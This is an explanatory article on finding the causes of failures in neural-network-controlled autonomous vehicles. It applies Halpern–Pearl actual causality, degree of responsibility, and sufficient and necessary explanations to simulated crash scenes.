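# Explaining failures of neural-network-controlled autonomous systems when many environmental factors interact

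## Failures of learned controllers and the questions an explanation answers

Failure explanation for autonomous systems, such as driverless cars, warehouse robots and drones, is the search for the features of a machine's surroundings that caused it to fail. Engineers call these machines cyber-physical systems, meaning that software reads sensors and moves a physical body, and increasingly use neural networks to steer them. After a crash, an investigator can check the rules in a conventional steering program, but a trained network contains only fitted numbers, so the investigator has to work from its behaviour.

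A car's surroundings can also make its failures hard to explain. A crash on a bend with fifteen obstacles, patchy fog and a low sun has many possible causes, some of which may matter only in combination. Identifying the obstacle the car hit is easy but usually doesn't help an engineer, who needs to know why the car was heading for it.

### The loop from sensor to motion

Sensors such as cameras or lidar, which measures distances with laser light, take a reading. A perception module turns the reading into a description of the scene, such as a list of nearby objects and their positions. The controller uses this description to output steering and acceleration commands. The vehicle moves, and the sensors take their next reading from a new place. Engineers call this cycle a closed loop because each action changes what the system senses next. Some designs combine perception and control in one network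 that maps sensor images directly to steering commands.

Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, write the loop as three equations:

- z = h(ξ, env). The sensor model h produces an observation z from the system's state ξ (position, heading, speed and so on) and the environment env.
- u = g(z). The controller g turns the observation into a command u.
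- dξ/dt = f(ξ, u, env). The physics f determines how the state changes under that command.

Because the environment does not appear in the second equation, an obstacle that the car has not touched can affect the controller only by changing an observation. But one changed observation is enough to alter everything after it. A slightly different steering angle at second five puts the car in a slightly different place at second six, where the lidar returns a different image and the controller responds to it. An obstacle that the car passed safely may therefore help cause a collision much further along the track.

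This is why testing the network by itself reveals little about whether the whole system will fail. Researchers have good methods for checking whether a network's output stays stable when its input changes slightly. In *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2024) consider such checks inadequate here because the network's inputs and outputs are part of the control loop and the requirement applies to the whole system.

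Most work on explaining these failures treats g as a black box. Engineers can run it as often as they like, in any surroundings they can simulate, but they do not examine its internals. Sometimes they have no choice, because another company supplied the controller. Where they do have access, they can try white-box verification, which uses the system's equations to compute whether it can ever reach an unsafe state. That question is undecidable in general, and existing methods work for fairly simple systems or for networks with a convenient structure. The black-box approach avoids those limits but yields knowledge only about simulated runs.

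Developers usually train such controllers by reinforcement learning, in which the network improves through trial and error, or by having the network imitate a human driver or an older controller. Neither method guarantees the behaviour the developers wanted. A well-trained controller rarely fails, so investigators have few failures to study.

### Checking a run against a specification

A specification is a checkable statement of what the system must do or avoid. It applies to a trajectory, the record of the system's states over a whole run. Engineers often write specifications in temporal logic, a formal language with operators for "always" and "eventually", so that a program can check a trajectory against them.

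Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, work through a simple case, a simulated vehicle with an automatic transmission. The requirement is G[0,20](speed ≤ 120): at every moment of the first 20 seconds, speed must not exceed 120. A plain check returns pass or fail. Signal temporal logic, the variant they use, also assigns a number called the robustness score, which is positive for a pass and negative for a violation, and whose size gives the margin. For this requirement the score is

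ρ = 120 − (highest speed in the first 20 seconds).

In one run the speed peaks at about 119.6 within the window, for a score of +0.42. The vehicle goes over 120 shortly afterwards, but the window has closed by then, so the run passes. In another run the speed reaches 120.2 at second 20, and the score is −0.21.

A few rules determine the scores of longer requirements. "Always" takes the lowest score over time, and "eventually" takes the highest. "A and B" takes the lower of the two scores, and "not" flips the sign.

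### Finding a failure is not explaining it

Falsification searches in simulation for an environment in which the system breaks its specification. A robustness score turns this search into a minimisation problem. The search method tries an environment, computes its score, then tries another that seems likely to score lower, and stops when the score drops below zero. Simulations are slow, so researchers compare methods by how many simulations each one needs.

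For the speed limit above, an input consists of seven throttle settings and three brake settings, spaced evenly over 50 seconds, and the simulator fills in the values between them. Uniform random sampling never broke the limit in ten attempts of up to 1,500 simulations each. The best tool in a 2025 competition needed 4.8 simulations on average. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues gave a large language model the task, the requirement and the names of the signals, and its first input broke the limit every time. Full throttle with no braking is easy to guess for anyone who knows what a throttle does. On four of the 21 specifications in their tests, the method found no violation within 100 simulations.

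The winning input proves that the vehicle can break the limit, but it does little to explain why. All seven throttle settings are at maximum, including those at roughly 42 and 50 seconds, which cannot have contributed to a violation at second 20. The list of ten numbers does not distinguish these two settings from the ones that mattered. The falsifier also computes when the margin was smallest, which gives the time of the failure but not its cause.

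The near miss is more informative. Its throttle is at maximum for the first three settings and zero for the other four, its brakes are off as before, and it passes. So full throttle in the first three settings was not enough to cause the failure, which required some throttle in the last four. Every method for explaining failures relies on comparisons of this kind. They involve setting a chosen variable to a new value and running the system again, which causal analysts call an intervention.

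*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) lists two closely related tasks alongside falsification: finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability that the system fails. These help someone decide whether to deploy a car, but they don't identify what caused a given crash.

### The LiteRacer car

Much of the recent work on causal explanation uses one small example, a car in an open-source Python simulator called LiteRacer. The car must reach the end of a winding track, 1.6 length units wide, without hitting an obstacle or leaving the road. Its lidar covers 72 degrees to either side, reaches 2 units ahead, and produces a 100-by-50-pixel image. Once per simulated second, a neural network uses the latest image and the current steering angle to set the car's acceleration and the rate at which the wheels turn.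 Elimelech and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning on randomly varied scenes until its performance levelled off, then treated it as a black box.

The task is expressed as a temporal-logic formula with three parts: the whole car is eventually inside the end zone, it never overlaps an obstacle, and it never overlaps the shoulder of the track. A car that parks only partly inside the end zone therefore fails the task even if it hits nothing.

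The robustness score from the previous example does not work here because the formula concerns regions of a flat map, while the car's state combines position with heading, steering angle and speed. This leaves no well-defined distance between a trajectory and a violation. Elimelech and colleagues instead use the smallest gap between the car and any obstacle or shoulder during the run. Stanford AI Lab lists this kind of measure, called miss distance, as a common alternative to temporal-logic robustness. It is a sensible guide for a search, but it covers only the collision part of the task, so the parked car would score well.

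In the 2024 experiments, which used a sine-shaped track with three obstacles, random placement took an average of 182 layouts and 11,564 calls to the network to make the trained car crash. Each run therefore involved about 64 decisions, any of which could have led to a crash. The best guided search needed only 89 layouts and 4,524 calls. It shifted obstacles in an existing layout and re-simulated only from the point where the lidar could detect the change.

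The search produces a complete layout in which the car crashes. The steps that led to this layout do not help explain the crash, since they are random shifts that happened to end in a collision. For their 2026 study of explanation, Elimelech and colleagues used this search to collect 32 crashes in scenes with 6 to 15 obstacles, and then asked which obstacles were responsible for each crash.

The second test bed is MetaDrive (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021), a driving simulator that assembles roads from standard blocks and scatters cones, barriers and broken-down vehicles over them. A physics engine models the car's chassis and wheels. The learned drivers receive 240 lidar-like distance readings, the car's own state and directions to the destination.

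The researchers assume that in both simulators a scene fully determines the run, so repeating the scene repeats the crash. Under this assumption, one rerun with an obstacle removed is enough to establish the effect of removing it.

### One crash, or crashes in general

The causal claims "these obstacles caused this crash" and "fog raises the crash rate" need different evidence. Philosophers call the first kind actual causality, which concerns a single event, and the second type causality, which is general. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives "smoking causes lung cancer" as an example of type causality. His example of actual causality is the claim that a car's faulty brakes caused an accident in which the driver was also drunk and rain was pouring down.

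To support the claim about fog, an engineer simulates many drives with and without fog and compares the crash rates. To support the claim about the obstacles, the engineer changes parts of the one scene that ended in a crash and reruns it. Neither result can replace the other. Suppose a car crashes in 10 of 1,000 clear-weather scenes and in 20 of the same scenes once fog is added, and that fog never prevents a crash. Fog has doubled the crash rate, but half of the foggy crashes would have happened in clear weather too. The rates do not show which half, so an investigator cannot conclude from them alone that fog caused a particular crash.

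Conversely, an explanation of one crash may not apply to other scenes. Two obstacles may be fully responsible for a crash because of exactly where they stood, but the same two might be harmless half a car's length further along the track.

Elimelech and colleagues favor explaining single events. They argue that the statistical approach to causality learns from many past cases to predict new ones, which makes it unsuitable for explaining one particular failure that may be very rare. That seems right for their purpose. It would be the wrong choice for a fleet operator deciding whether to keep cars off the road in fog, who needs the general claim and has little use for an explanation of any one crash. Defining exactly what makes something a cause of a single event is harder, and logicians have revised their definitions several times.

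### Reproducing the failure and avoiding it

An engineer who asks why a crash happened may want to reproduce the failure or to avoid it. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes explanations by these two goals. To reproduce the failure, the engineer needs to know which conditions are enough to cause it. Holding those conditions fixed and varying everything else then generates related failures for debugging, which is valuable when failures are scarce. To avoid the failure, the engineer needs to know what to change, preferably the smallest change that works. This might be an emergency measure that lets a stuck robot finish its job, or a later repair that prevents a recurrence.

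Whatever produces a crash is not necessarily what one should remove to prevent it, as a LiteRacer scene from the same paper shows. In this scene, the car crashes into obstacle 6. The researchers' interventions on the scene had the following results.

| Obstacles in the scene | Same crash? |
|---|---|
| All of them (the original scene) | Yes |
| Only 3, 5 and 6 | Yes |
| Only 1, 5 and 6 | Yes |
| All except 3 | Yes |
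| All except 1 and 3 | No |
| Only 1 and 3 | No |

Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are together enough to cause the crash, and no two of them are enough without the third. If an engineer removed only obstacle 3, the car would still crash, because obstacle 1 can take its place. Removing both 1 and 3 prevents the crash, but a track with only those two obstacles does not produce it. A correct answer to "Which obstacles are enough to cause the crash?" would therefore mislead an engineer asking "Which obstacles should I remove to prevent it?", and vice versa.

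Removing obstacle 6 would trivially prevent a crash into obstacle 6, so Yaacov and colleagues keep the struck obstacle in place in their experiments and make the algorithm look for something else. This also suits cases in which nobody could have moved the object, such as a bridge pillar. They count a failure as avoided when the original one no longer occurs, and they treat crashes into different obstacles as different failures. A car that misses obstacle 6 but hits obstacle 4 has therefore avoided the original crash. Anyone who wants the car to reach the end of the track has to check for that separately.

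## Choosing a definition of cause

The simplest test of whether one event caused another is the but-for test, under which A is a cause of B if both happened and B would not have happened but for A. David Hume gave a version of the test in 1748, and the philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on it in 1973. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, describe it as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in injury lawsuits. Engineers with a simulator also use it, usually without naming it, when they remove one obstacle and run the scene again to see whether the car still crashes.

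The test fails when an outcome has a backup cause. In the LiteRacer crash, removing only obstacle 1 or only obstacle 3 doesn't prevent the crash, because the other can take its place. An engineer who tests obstacles one at a time would therefore wrongly conclude that neither was a cause. Philosophers used much smaller examples to work out why the test fails in such cases.

### Arsonists and rock-throwers

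*Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2005) describes two arsonists who drop lit matches in different parts of a dry forest. Either match alone would burn down the whole forest. Neither match passes the but-for test, because the forest would have burned without it, so the fire appears to have no cause. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In a damper forest that burns only if both matches fall, the test works, and each arsonist is a cause.

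Preemption is harder to deal with. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters the bottle. If either of them hadn't thrown, the other's rock would still have shattered it, so both throws fail the test. But only Suzy's throw broke the bottle, so a good definition has to treat the two throws differently.

Describing the outcome more precisely lets Suzy's throw pass the test, but it also counts too many other things as causes. Without her throw, the bottle would have shattered a moment later, so that exact shattering would not have happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains why Lewis rejected this approach. Suppose a poison kills more slowly on a full stomach. The victim's dinner affected the exact time and manner of death, so eating dinner becomes a cause of death.

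The repair would be even worse for a simulated car. Any obstacle that changes a lidar image may shift the car's path slightly. If a crash a few centimetres to the left counts as a different crash, then almost every obstacle within sensor range is a cause of the crash that happened. This is a good reason to group crashes into failure types. But when one cause is removed, a backup cause is more likely to produce the same type of failure than the exact same crash, so backups remain a problem.

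### Halpern and Pearl's definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl start with a causal model M, which consists of variables and structural equations that give the value of each variable in terms of others. A context u supplies the background that the model takes for granted, such as arsonists' motives in a model of a fire. An intervention, written [X ← x], replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves the other equations unchanged. The notation (M, u) ⊨ φ means that φ is true in model M with context u.

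In Halpern's 2015 definition, X = x is an actual cause of φ in (M, u) if it meets three conditions. X may be one variable or several.

- **AC1:** (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ. The supposed cause and the outcome both happened.
- **AC2:** There is a set W of variables, whose actual values are w, and an alternative setting x′ of X, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. If one changes X and holds the variables in W at the values they actually had, the outcome does not happen. W may be empty.
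- **AC3:** X is minimal, which means that no smaller part of X meets AC1 and AC2. Without this condition, dropping a match and sneezing would together count as a cause of the fire.

When W is empty and X is a single variable, AC2 is the but-for test. AC2 also lets an analyst hold other variables fixed while changing the supposed cause, but only at their actual values.

For the fire, let A₁ be 1 if the first arsonist drops a match, let A₂ be 1 if the second does, and let F = max(A₁, A₂). Both arsonists drop matches, so setting A₁ to 0 while holding A₂ at its actual value of 1 leaves F at 1. Setting both to 0 gives F = 0. The cause is therefore the pair A₁ = 1 and A₂ = 1, and each arsonist is only part of a cause. In the damp forest, where F = min(A₁, A₂), each arsonist alone is a cause.

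The rock-throwing example needs a more detailed model. ST and BT record whether Suzy and Billy throw, SH and BH record whether their rocks hit the bottle, and BS records whether the bottle shatters. Suzy's rock hits if she throws (SH = ST). Billy's rock hits if he throws and Suzy's has not already hit (BH = BT ∧ ¬SH). The bottle shatters if either rock hits it (BS = SH ∨ BH).

| Case | ST | BT | SH | BH | BS |
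|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw, BH frozen at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Billy does not throw | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, so AC2 permits freezing BH at 0. The bottle then survives if Suzy does not throw, so her throw is a cause. No choice of frozen variables makes the bottle's shattering depend on Billy's throw, because Suzy's rock hits the bottle whether or not he throws. Billy's throw is not part of a cause either, since the pair of throws fails AC3 because Suzy's alone is enough.

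The restriction to actual values was a late addition. Halpern and Pearl's original 2001 definition let an analyst set the other variables to values they never had, subject to some safeguards, and this produced odd results. Suppose A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C shoots a prisoner dead. The definition allows the analyst to consider a case where B shot and C did not, and in that case A's loading of the gun would have mattered. It therefore counts A's loading as a cause of the death, even though B's gun played no part in it. Under a revision published in 2005, A's loading no longer counts as a cause, but critics found other counterexamples.

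Freezing variables only at their actual values resolves most of these cases and is simpler to apply. It also makes causes easier to check, but Halpern proves that checking is still NP-complete even for a single variable, so no known method is fast on every large model.

In the dry-forest example, each match is a cause under the 2001 and 2005 definitions but only part of a cause under the 2015 one. Elimelech and colleagues call each arsonist an actual cause, which fits the older usage. The disagreement is mostly about wording, but anyone who reads "obstacle 3 is a cause" in the work on vehicles should check whether it means obstacle 3 alone or together with others.

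### Definitions for a scene full of obstacles

To apply this to a crash, Yaacov and colleagues build a model with one variable per obstacle, equal to 1 if the obstacle is present and 0 if it is removed. The outcome variable O is 1 if the run ends in the same type of failure as the original and 0 otherwise. In context u₁, every obstacle is present, and in u₀ the track is empty. They define two kinds of explanation.

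A **sufficient explanation** is a set V_suf of obstacles such that

(M, u₀) ⊨ [V_suf ← 1] (O = 1),

and no strict subset of V_suf has this property. Starting from an empty track, putting these obstacles back brings back the crash.

A **necessary explanation** is a set V_nec of obstacles such that

(M, u₁) ⊨ [V_nec ← 0] (O = 0),

and again no strict subset has this property. Starting from the full scene, taking these obstacles away stops the crash.

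A set is minimal if every member is needed, even if a smaller set exists, so a scene can have one necessary explanation with a single obstacle and another with four. The crash may still have been possible without a particular member of a necessary explanation. If a scene has several necessary explanations, removing all the members of any one of them is enough to prevent the crash.

In such a simple model, Halpern's definition of a cause reduces to that of a necessary explanation. No variables lie between the obstacles and the outcome, and the obstacles that the analyst does not remove already have their actual values, so freezing them changes nothing. AC2 then requires only that removing the set of obstacles changes the outcome. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) defines an actual cause this way, with no frozen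 variables.

Because the model is so simple, it cannot distinguish overdetermination from preemption. Obstacles 1 and 3 may both have pushed the car towards obstacle 6, like the two matches, or obstacle 1 may have done so alone and obstacle 3 would have done so only in its absence, like Billy's rock. Adding and removing obstacles could give the same results in either case. An engineer who only wants to prevent the crash can ignore the difference, since both obstacles have to be removed either way. But finding out what the controller responded to requires a model with variables for what happened along the way, such as the car's heading after it passed each obstacle.

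### Working through the crash scene

In these terms, {3, 5, 6} and {1, 5, 6} are sufficient explanations of the crash into obstacle 6, and {1, 3} is a necessary one. Yaacov and colleagues offer these as illustrations and not as a full list. To see how the definitions fit together, it helps to idealise the scene with two assumptions that go beyond their results:

1. There are no other sufficient explanations.
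2. The scene is monotone, meaning that adding obstacles to a set that produces the crash never prevents it. Real scenes can break this assumption, since an extra obstacle may steer the car out of trouble.

Writing vᵢ for the variable of obstacle i, the whole idealised scene reduces to one equation:

O = v₅ ∧ v₆ ∧ (v₁ ∨ v₃).

The car crashes if obstacles 5 and 6 are both present along with at least one of obstacles 1 and 3. Obstacles 5 and 6 are like the matches in the damp forest, where the fire needs both, and obstacles 1 and 3 are like the matches in the dry forest, where either is enough.

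Removing 5 makes O zero, and so does removing 6. Removing 1 or 3 alone does not, but removing both does. The necessary explanations are therefore {5}, {6} and {1, 3}. The set {1, 5} also stops the crash, but it is not minimal because removing 5 is enough. If the engineer cannot move the struck obstacle, {5} and {1, 3} are the remaining options.

There is a general rule behind this. In a monotone scene, removing a set of obstacles stops the crash exactly when the set contains at least one member of every sufficient explanation. Mathematicians call it a hitting set, and the necessary explanations are the minimal hitting sets. The proof has two halves:

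- Suppose the removed set misses some sufficient explanation. All of that explanation's obstacles are still on the track, and they are enough for the crash. The other remaining obstacles cannot prevent it, because the scene is monotone. So the car still crashes.
- Suppose the removed set hits every sufficient explanation, but the car still crashes. Take obstacles away from what remains until every one left is needed for the crash. The result is a sufficient explanation that the removed set did not touch, which contradicts the assumption.

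The rule also works in reverse. The minimal sets that hit all of {5}, {6} and {1, 3} are the sufficient explanations, {1, 5, 6} and {3, 5, 6}. In a monotone scene, then, a complete list of either kind determines the other.

Yaacov and colleagues write that neither kind of explanation can be deduced from the other. This is true in an engineer's usual situation, with one or two explanations and no guarantee of monotonicity. If the scene is monotone, someone who knows only that {3, 5, 6} is sufficient can infer that any successful removal must include 3, 5 or 6, but not which of them would work alone.

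### Degree of responsibility

So far, an obstacle either belongs to an explanation or does not, but an engineer with nineteen obstacles to investigate may also want to rank them. Chockler and Halpern offer a way to do this in *Responsibility and Blame*, which they illustrate with an election. Each vote for the winner is decisive in a 6–5 victory, whereas no single vote is decisive in an 11–0 victory, though each still contributes something.

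They define the degree of responsibility of X = x for an outcome as

1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other variables that must change before the outcome depends on X. If X = x is not a cause at all, its degree of responsibility is 0. In the 6–5 election k is 0, and each winning voter has responsibility 1. In the 11–0 election five other voters must switch sides before any one vote becomes decisive, so each voter has responsibility 1/6. At 1001–0 it falls to 1/501.

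Yaacov and colleagues define an obstacle's degree as one divided by the size of the smallest necessary explanation that contains it, or 0 if none does. In a monotone scene, this is the same measure. If that explanation has m members, removing the other m − 1 makes the obstacle decisive, so k = m − 1.

In the idealised scene, obstacles 5 and 6 each have responsibility 1, because each is a necessary explanation by itself. Obstacles 1 and 3 each have responsibility 1/2, and every other obstacle has 0. Testing obstacles one at a time would have found 5 and 6 but given 1 and 3 the same score as an obstacle with no effect.

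An obstacle's responsibility reflects only how many other obstacles have to be removed before this one matters. The numbers are not shares of the crash, since they add up to 3 in this scene and to 11/6 in the 11–0 election. They also don't give the probability that an obstacle caused anything. An obstacle gets the same score whether the engineer would have to shift it by a centimetre or by the width of the road. The distance-weighted version from Yaacov and colleagues addresses this limitation.

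Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility, which is not a moral notion here, from degree of blame, which is the expected responsibility given what the agent knew or should have known. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one has a live bullet and none of them knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has responsibility 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Whether a manufacturer should have foreseen a crash is closer to a question of blame, so an obstacle's responsibility score won't settle it.

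### Matching the definition to the aim

Nobody has to pick a single definition for all purposes, since each one suits a different aim.

| Aim | Definition to use | Answer in the idealised scene |
|---|---|---|
| Recreate the crash for debugging | Sufficient explanation | {3, 5, 6} or {1, 5, 6} |
| Prevent the crash | Necessary explanation | {5}, {6} or {1, 3} |
| Rank obstacles for closer study | Degree of responsibility | 1 for obstacles 5 and 6, 1/2 for 1 and 3, 0 for the rest |
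| Find out which of two substitutes actually acted | Halpern's definition, with variables for intermediate events | Unknown, since the scene's equation covers only presence and absence |

### Objection: the verdict depends on the variables

Suzy's throw is a cause in the model that includes the hits. If the analyst leaves out the variables for the hits, SH and BH, and writes BS = ST ∨ BT, the model has the same form as the dry forest, and Suzy's and Billy's throws become equal parts of one cause. Chockler and Halpern find that her responsibility is 1/2 in the smaller model and 1 in the larger one, although both models describe the same events.

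An analyst can deliberately change the verdict by adding a variable to the model. Halpern takes a fire like the one in the dry forest, with lightning in place of one arsonist, and adds a variable for "the match fell and lightning did not strike". The fire happens if lightning strikes or if this new variable is 1. Since lightning did strike, the new variable was 0, and the analyst may hold it at that value. There is then no fire without lightning, so the lightning is a cause by itself and the match isn't part of any cause.

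Halpern considers this a feature. He argues that a modeler who adds the variable is interested in whether the fire came about through lightning, and the verdict answers that question. Halpern and Hitchcock defend the same view with the example of a traffic accident. A traffic engineer may blame the road design, an educator the driver's poor training, a sociologist the pub nearby and a psychologist the driver's recent break-up. Each answer is reasonable, and each expert would choose different variables. Once they have chosen, however, the equations must match the facts, such as whether the car would still crash on a better road.

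On its own, that reply would let a lawyer pick whichever model clears the client, so philosophers have proposed limits on which models are acceptable. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest that a model's verdict should be stable, meaning that adding variables should not overturn it. This rules out the small model of the rocks. But the lightning example shows that a well-placed variable can overturn a verdict that looked good, so stability cannot be the whole answer. Another proposal is that a model should have enough variables to capture the essential structure of the situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this is circular if the aim is to define causation from scratch, since the essential structure is presumably the causal structure.

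The circularity need not worry engineers, who are not trying to define causation from scratch, but the dependence on variables should. A factor with no variable in the model can never count as a cause, however much it mattered. Halpern and Pearl give the example of oxygen, which a model of a forest fire usually leaves out but which might well matter in an analysis of fires on Mount Everest. Similarly, if a model's only variables are obstacles, an analysis using it can identify only obstacles as causes. The fog, the bend or a badly trained controller will never be among the causes it finds, but that is no evidence that they were harmless.

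### Objection: the equations leave out what is normal

Suppose an assassin has poison but decides at the last minute not to use it. A bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's coffee anyway, and the victim survives. Most people would say the antidote had nothing to do with the survival, but the 2015 definition makes it part of a cause. The victim would survive if there was no poison or there was an antidote, and both conditions held. The forest fire has the same structure, since either match would have burned the forest and both fell. The definition makes each match part of a cause of the fire for the same reason.

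Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, treats such cases as a serious defect in the Halpern–Pearl definition and repairs it by ranking situations by how normal they are. When testing a cause, the analyst may consider only situations at least as normal as the actual one. This rules out a world in which someone poisons the coffee, so the antidote no longer counts as a cause. The arsonists' matches still count, because a world in which neither arsonist drops a match is normal.

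Halpern and Hitchcock describe someone who always leaves work at 5:30 and normally gets home at 6:00, but one day arrives at 6:10 because of unusually bad traffic. Leaving at 5:20 would also have prevented the late arrival, but people blame the traffic.

"Normal" can mean frequent, typical of its kind, expected by convention or required by morality, and these meanings can conflict. Driving 10 over the limit on a road where everyone does it is normal in the sense of frequent, but it still breaks the law. Halpern and Hitchcock accept that an analyst who uses a normality ranking has to justify it, as well as the variables and the equations.

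The philosophers Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer argue that the ranking is unnecessary. In their view, the two cases seem alike only because the models leave out too much, and people's sense of what is normal merely biases which causes come to mind. The 2015 definition gives this some support if the model includes a variable for whether the antidote neutralised any poison. With that variable held at its actual value, "no", the victim dies if the assassin uses the poison, so the assassin's restraint is a cause by itself and the antidote isn't part of any cause.

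But the same variable doesn't help with another version Halpern discusses, in which the assassin poisons the coffee only because the bodyguard has added the antidote, to make the bodyguard look good. If we hold the poisoning fixed and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so the antidote counts as a cause of survival. Most people find that wrong, since without the antidote there would have been no poison. Halpern again excludes the world where the assassin poisons the coffee without the antidote, because it is abnormal. So richer models seem to reduce the need for a ranking, but probably don't eliminate it.

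The obstacle definitions already include a judgement of this kind. A sufficient explanation starts from the empty track, so every obstacle is absent by default. That is sensible for cones scattered on a test course. On a city street, where parked cars are normal, an engineer might prefer to start with the parked cars in place and ask which additional objects caused the crash. The resulting list could be shorter, because it would no longer need to include the parked cars.

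### Objection: the definitions follow intuitions case by case

In *What caused what?* (2017), Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues object to the practice of proposing a definition of cause that fits the known examples, then revising it when someone finds a counterexample. They argue that this gives little reason to trust the definition outside the examples already tested, especially in systems such as neural networks, where people have no intuitions to check it against. Their own account starts from general principles and averages over all the alternative states of the system, whereas Halpern's looks for a single revealing change.

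Halpern knows of no convincing argument that any definition of cause is the right one, and thinks the best one can do is show that a definition is useful.

This matters a good deal to anyone studying what causation is, but much less for explaining the crash scene. Calling {1, 3} a necessary explanation means that the crash stops when the engineer removes both obstacles and persists when the engineer removes either one alone. Three simulations can check this, and their results don't depend on which theory of causation is correct.

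## Building a causal model from a failed run

An investigator can use three simulations to determine whether removing two obstacles stops a crash, but must first decide what "removing" means, what else stays fixed and what counts as the same crash. These decisions make up the causal model. Elimelech and colleagues adapted their model from earlier work on image classifiers, which take pixels as input and output a single label. A car differs from a classifier in several ways, so copying the classifier's model unchanged will produce wrong explanations.

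### One switch for each obstacle

When an obstacle's on/off variable is 0, the simulator receives a neutral value in place of the obstacle, which cancels its influence. The simulator, with the network inside it, takes the place of an explicit equation linking these variables to the outcome O. Researchers call this a two-layer model because the variables form one layer and the outcome forms the other. A scene with 6 obstacles has 2⁶ = 64 possible settings, and one with 15 has 32,768.

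Obstacles make better variables than lidar readings, even though the readings are what the network receives. The obstacles are in place before the run starts, and moving one does not move another. With lidar readings as variables, the explanation would probably be that the lidar showed obstacle 6 straight ahead just before the impact. That is true, but the reading was itself a result of earlier steering. The investigator also couldn't change the reading freely. As Elimelech and colleagues pointed out in 2024, only a simulation can produce a consistent stream of readings, because each one depends on where the car is.

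For an image classifier, the neutral value is a black pixel, stored as zero. Zero would not work for an obstacle's coordinates, because the LiteRacer car starts at (0, 0) and every "removed" obstacle would be placed on top of it. The car would crash at once even with all the switches off, and an investigator who counted any crash would conclude that no obstacle was needed to explain the original one. The neutral value therefore has to mean "absent". Yaacov and colleagues later replaced the switches with continuous positions so that the model could also represent small shifts. They added a separate symbol for absence, since every pair of coordinates is a place on the track.

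The obstacles in a sufficient explanation found this way are enough to reproduce the crash when all the others are absent, but adding some of the others back might still prevent it. *Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems* (Frenkel and Rutman Moshe, 2026) uses a stricter notion, in which a sufficient reason must fix the outcome whatever values the remaining inputs take. Checking this for three obstacles in a 15-obstacle scene would require running all 2¹² = 4,096 combinations of the other twelve, whereas checking that the three are enough on an otherwise empty track takes one run. The two notions agree if the scene is monotone, but an investigator rarely knows that in advance.

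### Road, fog and light stay fixed

Elimelech and colleagues give switches only to environment elements, which are optional and which the car can sense from only part of the track. They keep environment parameters, such as the track's shape, at their original values.

One reason is that the simulator places obstacles relative to the track. Suppose an investigator straightens a bend and the crash disappears. Straightening the bend also moved the obstacles, and any of those moves might have prevented the crash, so the bend itself may not have been the cause. A two-layer model cannot represent this dependence because it treats its inputs as independent. The other reason is that parameters such as the track's shape have no "absent" setting, whereas obstacles can be removed.

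A factor that is held fixed has no variable in the model, so it can never count as a cause. Elimelech and colleagues call these fixed parameters an implicit part of every explanation, and readers can easily forget them. A full explanation of a crash in fog would include them: "On this road, in this fog and in this light, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 were enough to cause the crash."

Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, uses an election example to discuss a similar move. Jack, who usually votes Republican, and Jill, who usually votes Democrat, both stay home, and the Republican wins by a landslide. If the modeller treats their preferences as fixed, Jack's staying home is no longer a cause of the result, though Jill's still is. Halpern finds this sensible in some cases but "somewhat draconian", because a preference must be either completely fixed or completely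 open to change.

Elimelech and colleagues argue that freezing parameters would be right even without the technical difficulties, since changing a parameter arguably changes the type of failure. This is convincing for the road's shape, because once the bend is gone, it is hard to say whether a later crash is the same one. It is much less convincing for fog, because clearing the fog moves no obstacles, and a car that still hits obstacle 6 has surely had the same kind of crash. Fog density also has a natural neutral value, zero, so an investigator who suspects the fog could give it a switch without breaking the two-layer model. Sun height is harder because no height counts as absent, so the investigator would have to choose a comparison, such as noon, and state it with the answer. Other methods vary weather and light across many runs, but they explain crashes in general rather than one particular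 crash.

Running the car on the empty track is a quick but partial check. If the car fails there too, obstacles are not needed for a failure, and the investigator should look at the frozen conditions and the controller. Yaacov and colleagues exclude these cases because their algorithm assumes that removing the obstacles prevents the crash. But a car that passes this test may still have crashed because of the fog, which might only matter when there are obstacles.

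### Obstacles the car never saw

Unlike a classifier, which receives a whole image at once, a car senses its surroundings piece by piece and may crash before it reaches most of them. The track in the 2024 experiments was about 15.7 units from end to end, and the lidar reaches 2 units, so a car that crashes a quarter of the way along has seen less than half the track.

Elimelech and colleagues show how treating every crash as the same failure can mislead an investigator. In a scene with four obstacles, the car crashes before it has seen the third and fourth. When they remove the second obstacle, the car still crashes, but the type of crash changes. The investigator would conclude that the second obstacle did not matter and would have to explain the failure using the other three, two of which the car had not seen before the original crash.

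They therefore allow only observed obstacles into an explanation. To find out whether the car observed an obstacle, the investigator can compare the lidar images with and without the obstacle at each of the car's recorded positions. If the images never differ, the obstacle cannot have affected the car's steering. This check doesn't require running the network or simulating the car's motion. If the investigator knows the sensor's range and angle, simple geometry is often enough.

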